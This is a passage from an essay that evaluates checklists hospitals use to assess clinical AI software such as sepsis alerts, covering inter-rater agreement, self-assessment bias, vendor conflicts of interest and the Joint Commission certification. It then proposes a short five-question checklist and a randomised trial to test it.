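If flagged patients get antibiotics sooner and missed patients wait no longer, the department has good reason to deploy the software. If missed patients wait longer, the department should stop the pilot, at least until it understands the delay, even if average treatment times improve.

### Has anyone tested the checklists?

These assessments are based mostly on expert opinion. CHAI set up groups of experts, surveyed its wider community and then discussed the results. It generally included a consideration if at least half of the respondents had rated it "Extremely Important". Physicians from medical specialty societies contributed to the AMA's guide, and URMC adapted a framework from the World Health Organization. Allen and colleagues tried their method on a hypothetical chatbot that seeks patients' consent to surgery.

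Kucenko acknowledges that one undergraduate did the research for the Hamburg checklist in eight weeks, that three experts commented on the draft, and that nobody had tried the checklist in practice. CHAI also presented its 2024 version for organisations to stress-test in the real world.

This process can show that experts consider the questions important, but not that hospital teams will answer them correctly or make better decisions.

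A basic test would be to have two teams assess the same software separately and compare their answers. There seems to be no published study of this kind for any of these assessments. Agreement would have to be well above what chance produces. Suppose each team ticks "Yes" for 90% of questions and they agree on 85%. That sounds good, but two teams ticking at random at the same rate would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

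(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These teams would be giving almost independent opinions about the questions that matter most, the few where the answer is "No".

There also seems to be no study comparing hospitals' decisions with and without one of these checklists. Surgical checklists offer a rough comparison. In a 2009 study at eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff introduced a World Health Organization safety checklist. When hospitals across Ontario later adopted surgical checklists, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario's death rate was already low, but a checklist may also help less when staff fill it in because they have to.

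Another weakness of self-assessment is that people often misjudge their own abilities. A 2006 systematic review in JAMA by Davis and colleagues covered 20 comparisons between physicians' ratings of their own competence and an outside measure. In 13, the two had little or no relationship, or an inverse one. Several studies found that the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

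These studies were about doctors' own competence, not their judgement of software, so the review is only indirect evidence about AI checklists. It applies most clearly to questions about people, such as the one in Kucenko's checklist about how the hospital will ensure that its staff have the knowledge and skills to use the software. If a hospital answers by asking staff whether they feel ready, the most confident may be the least able to supervise the software. Testing staff on the practice cases suggested earlier, which include the software's real errors, would give a much more useful answer.

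### What outside review can and cannot fix

The most common objection is that busy teams will tick the boxes without looking for evidence. CHAI's checklists for planning and for software in use have more than 40 questions each. If it takes half an hour to find the evidence for each question, these two stages alone would take over 40 hours per product. A hospital with 50 AI products would need more than 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year, so few hospitals will do this carefully for every product.

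Requiring evidence makes it harder to tick a box without doing the check, but it also makes a long checklist slower to complete. The solution is to ask for evidence only where a wrong answer could do serious harm. A team shouldn't have to document the font size on a sepsis alert as thoroughly as the number of cases the software missed.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. The person filling in a checklist is often someone who wants the software, such as a doctor who has championed it for a year. The vendor has an even stronger interest in a good result, yet Kucenko's checklist assigns five of its 20 questions to the vendor alone. One is whether the vendor's test conditions were representative of the hospital's clinical practice. Although the vendor knows how it tested the software, the hospital is a much better judge of its own patients.

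CHAI's Reviewer is a partial safeguard because the role may go to an executive at the same hospital or even at the developer, though CHAI would prefer organisations to seek an independent review as well. An executive who has already announced the project to the press might not assess it much more critically than the team does.

Outside review has started in the United States. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI issued guidance on AI. Its seven elements include governance, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. The Joint Commission called the guidance "initial" and "high-level", and CHAI wanted organisations to interpret it flexibly. Hospitals can adopt such general guidance easily, but they can also meet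 it with little effort.

The guidance has since led to a voluntary certification, which the Joint Commission (2026) launched in June for hospitals and health systems that use AI responsibly. CHAI (2026) released detailed playbooks in May to help organisations prepare for it, with contributions from more than 150 people who work on health AI.

Surveyors can ask questions that a hospital would not ask itself, and they have no stake in a particular product. But the certificate covers how the organisation governs AI and does not validate individual products, so a certified hospital could still run a sepsis model with a bad threshold.

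The first certificate is also not evidence that certification makes care safer. Hackensack Meridian, which received it in July, had set up its AI committees before it brought AI into clinical work, according to TechTarget. If well-run hospitals are the first to apply, certified hospitals will look safer than others even if certification changes nothing.

### When the vendor does not answer

Some questions have no good answer because the vendor hasn't done the research or won't share it. Kucenko cites a systematic review of machine learning in primary care, most of it decision support, that searched journals and the US and European registration databases and still found a lack of public evidence. The AMA treats missing information, such as results for different groups of patients, as a reason to investigate. This is sensible, but it gives a physician no way to proceed if the vendor doesn't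 respond.

A hospital can fill some gaps with a silent run, but it can't use one to find out how the vendor trained the model or what went wrong at other hospitals. A small practice may not be able to do a silent run. It would then have to rely on results from a hospital or regional body with similar patients, or do without the software.

Macrae asks how everyone who collects, holds and needs AI safety data will share it, and who will check it. These questions are useful because one hospital cannot resolve them alone. If the emergency department refuses the sepsis software because it misses too many patients, the next hospital should not need 50 days to learn this. But vendors may forbid customers to publish results, so before signing a contract, hospitals should ask for the right to share them.

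An answer can also go out of date if the vendor releases a new version, as Australia's *AI Clinical Use Guide* warns, or if the hospital starts treating different patients. CHAI repeats its last checkpoint at regular intervals, and Allen and colleagues want regular reviews for every risk category. A review date works best if approval expires that day unless the committee renews it, because a busy committee could otherwise leave the software running and postpone the review for years.

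### A shorter checklist, and a trial to test it

These problems suggest a much shorter assessment than most of those now available. It would have five stop questions:

1. Has the hospital measured the software's accuracy on its own patients, including the cases the software missed?
2. Can clinicians reject an output before it affects the patient, without the same output coming straight back?
3. In a test with real outputs, did the clinicians who will use the software catch enough of its errors without rejecting many correct outputs?
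4. Does a named person have the time and authority to monitor the software and switch it off?
5. Does the contract limit what the vendor may do with patients' data?

Each answer would need a number or a document with a date, and "unclear" would count as "no". The hospital would set its own standard for the first and third questions before looking at any results, because the right level depends on how harmful a missed error is, as in the earlier break-even calculation. About ten further questions, on matters such as cost, training and what to tell patients, would shape the plan but could not stop it on their own.

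Someone with no stake in the purchase would check the evidence and choose between refusal, a pilot and deployment. The assessment would have no total score. Approval would expire after a year, or sooner if the vendor updated the model, the hospital changed the threshold, or the number of alerts rose or fell by 25%.

With five stop questions and the same 5% rate of mistaken answers, about 23% of good projects would still face a needless pause. The independent reviewer should catch many of these errors, since a mistaken "no" is easy to correct once somebody asks for the evidence.

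This design is only a proposal, and it could fail in the same ways as the others. A trial could test it with files on eight real AI products, four that worked well and four in which a later study in hospitals found a serious flaw. The files would contain only what a buyer could have known at the time, including the results of a silent run. Hospital teams would decide whether to refuse, pilot or deploy each product. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would use the short checklist, and the rest would follow their usual process.

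With 24 teams in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of flawed products that teams refuse, assuming that a team's decisions on different products are only weakly correlated. The trial must also count how often teams refuse the four good products, because a checklist that made teams refuse more of everything would only have made them more suspicious. Because many teams would judge the same files, the trial would also measure how well they agree.

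The trial would still leave out the pressures of a real purchase, such as a discount about to expire or a chief executive who has already promised the software to the board. If the checklist did well in the trial, researchers could randomise hospitals to use it for their next purchases. A year after each purchase, an outside team would measure how many cases the software missed and how many of its errors clinicians had caught. This would take several years and require many hospitals to cooperate, but it would test whether the checklist keeps unsafe software away from patients.
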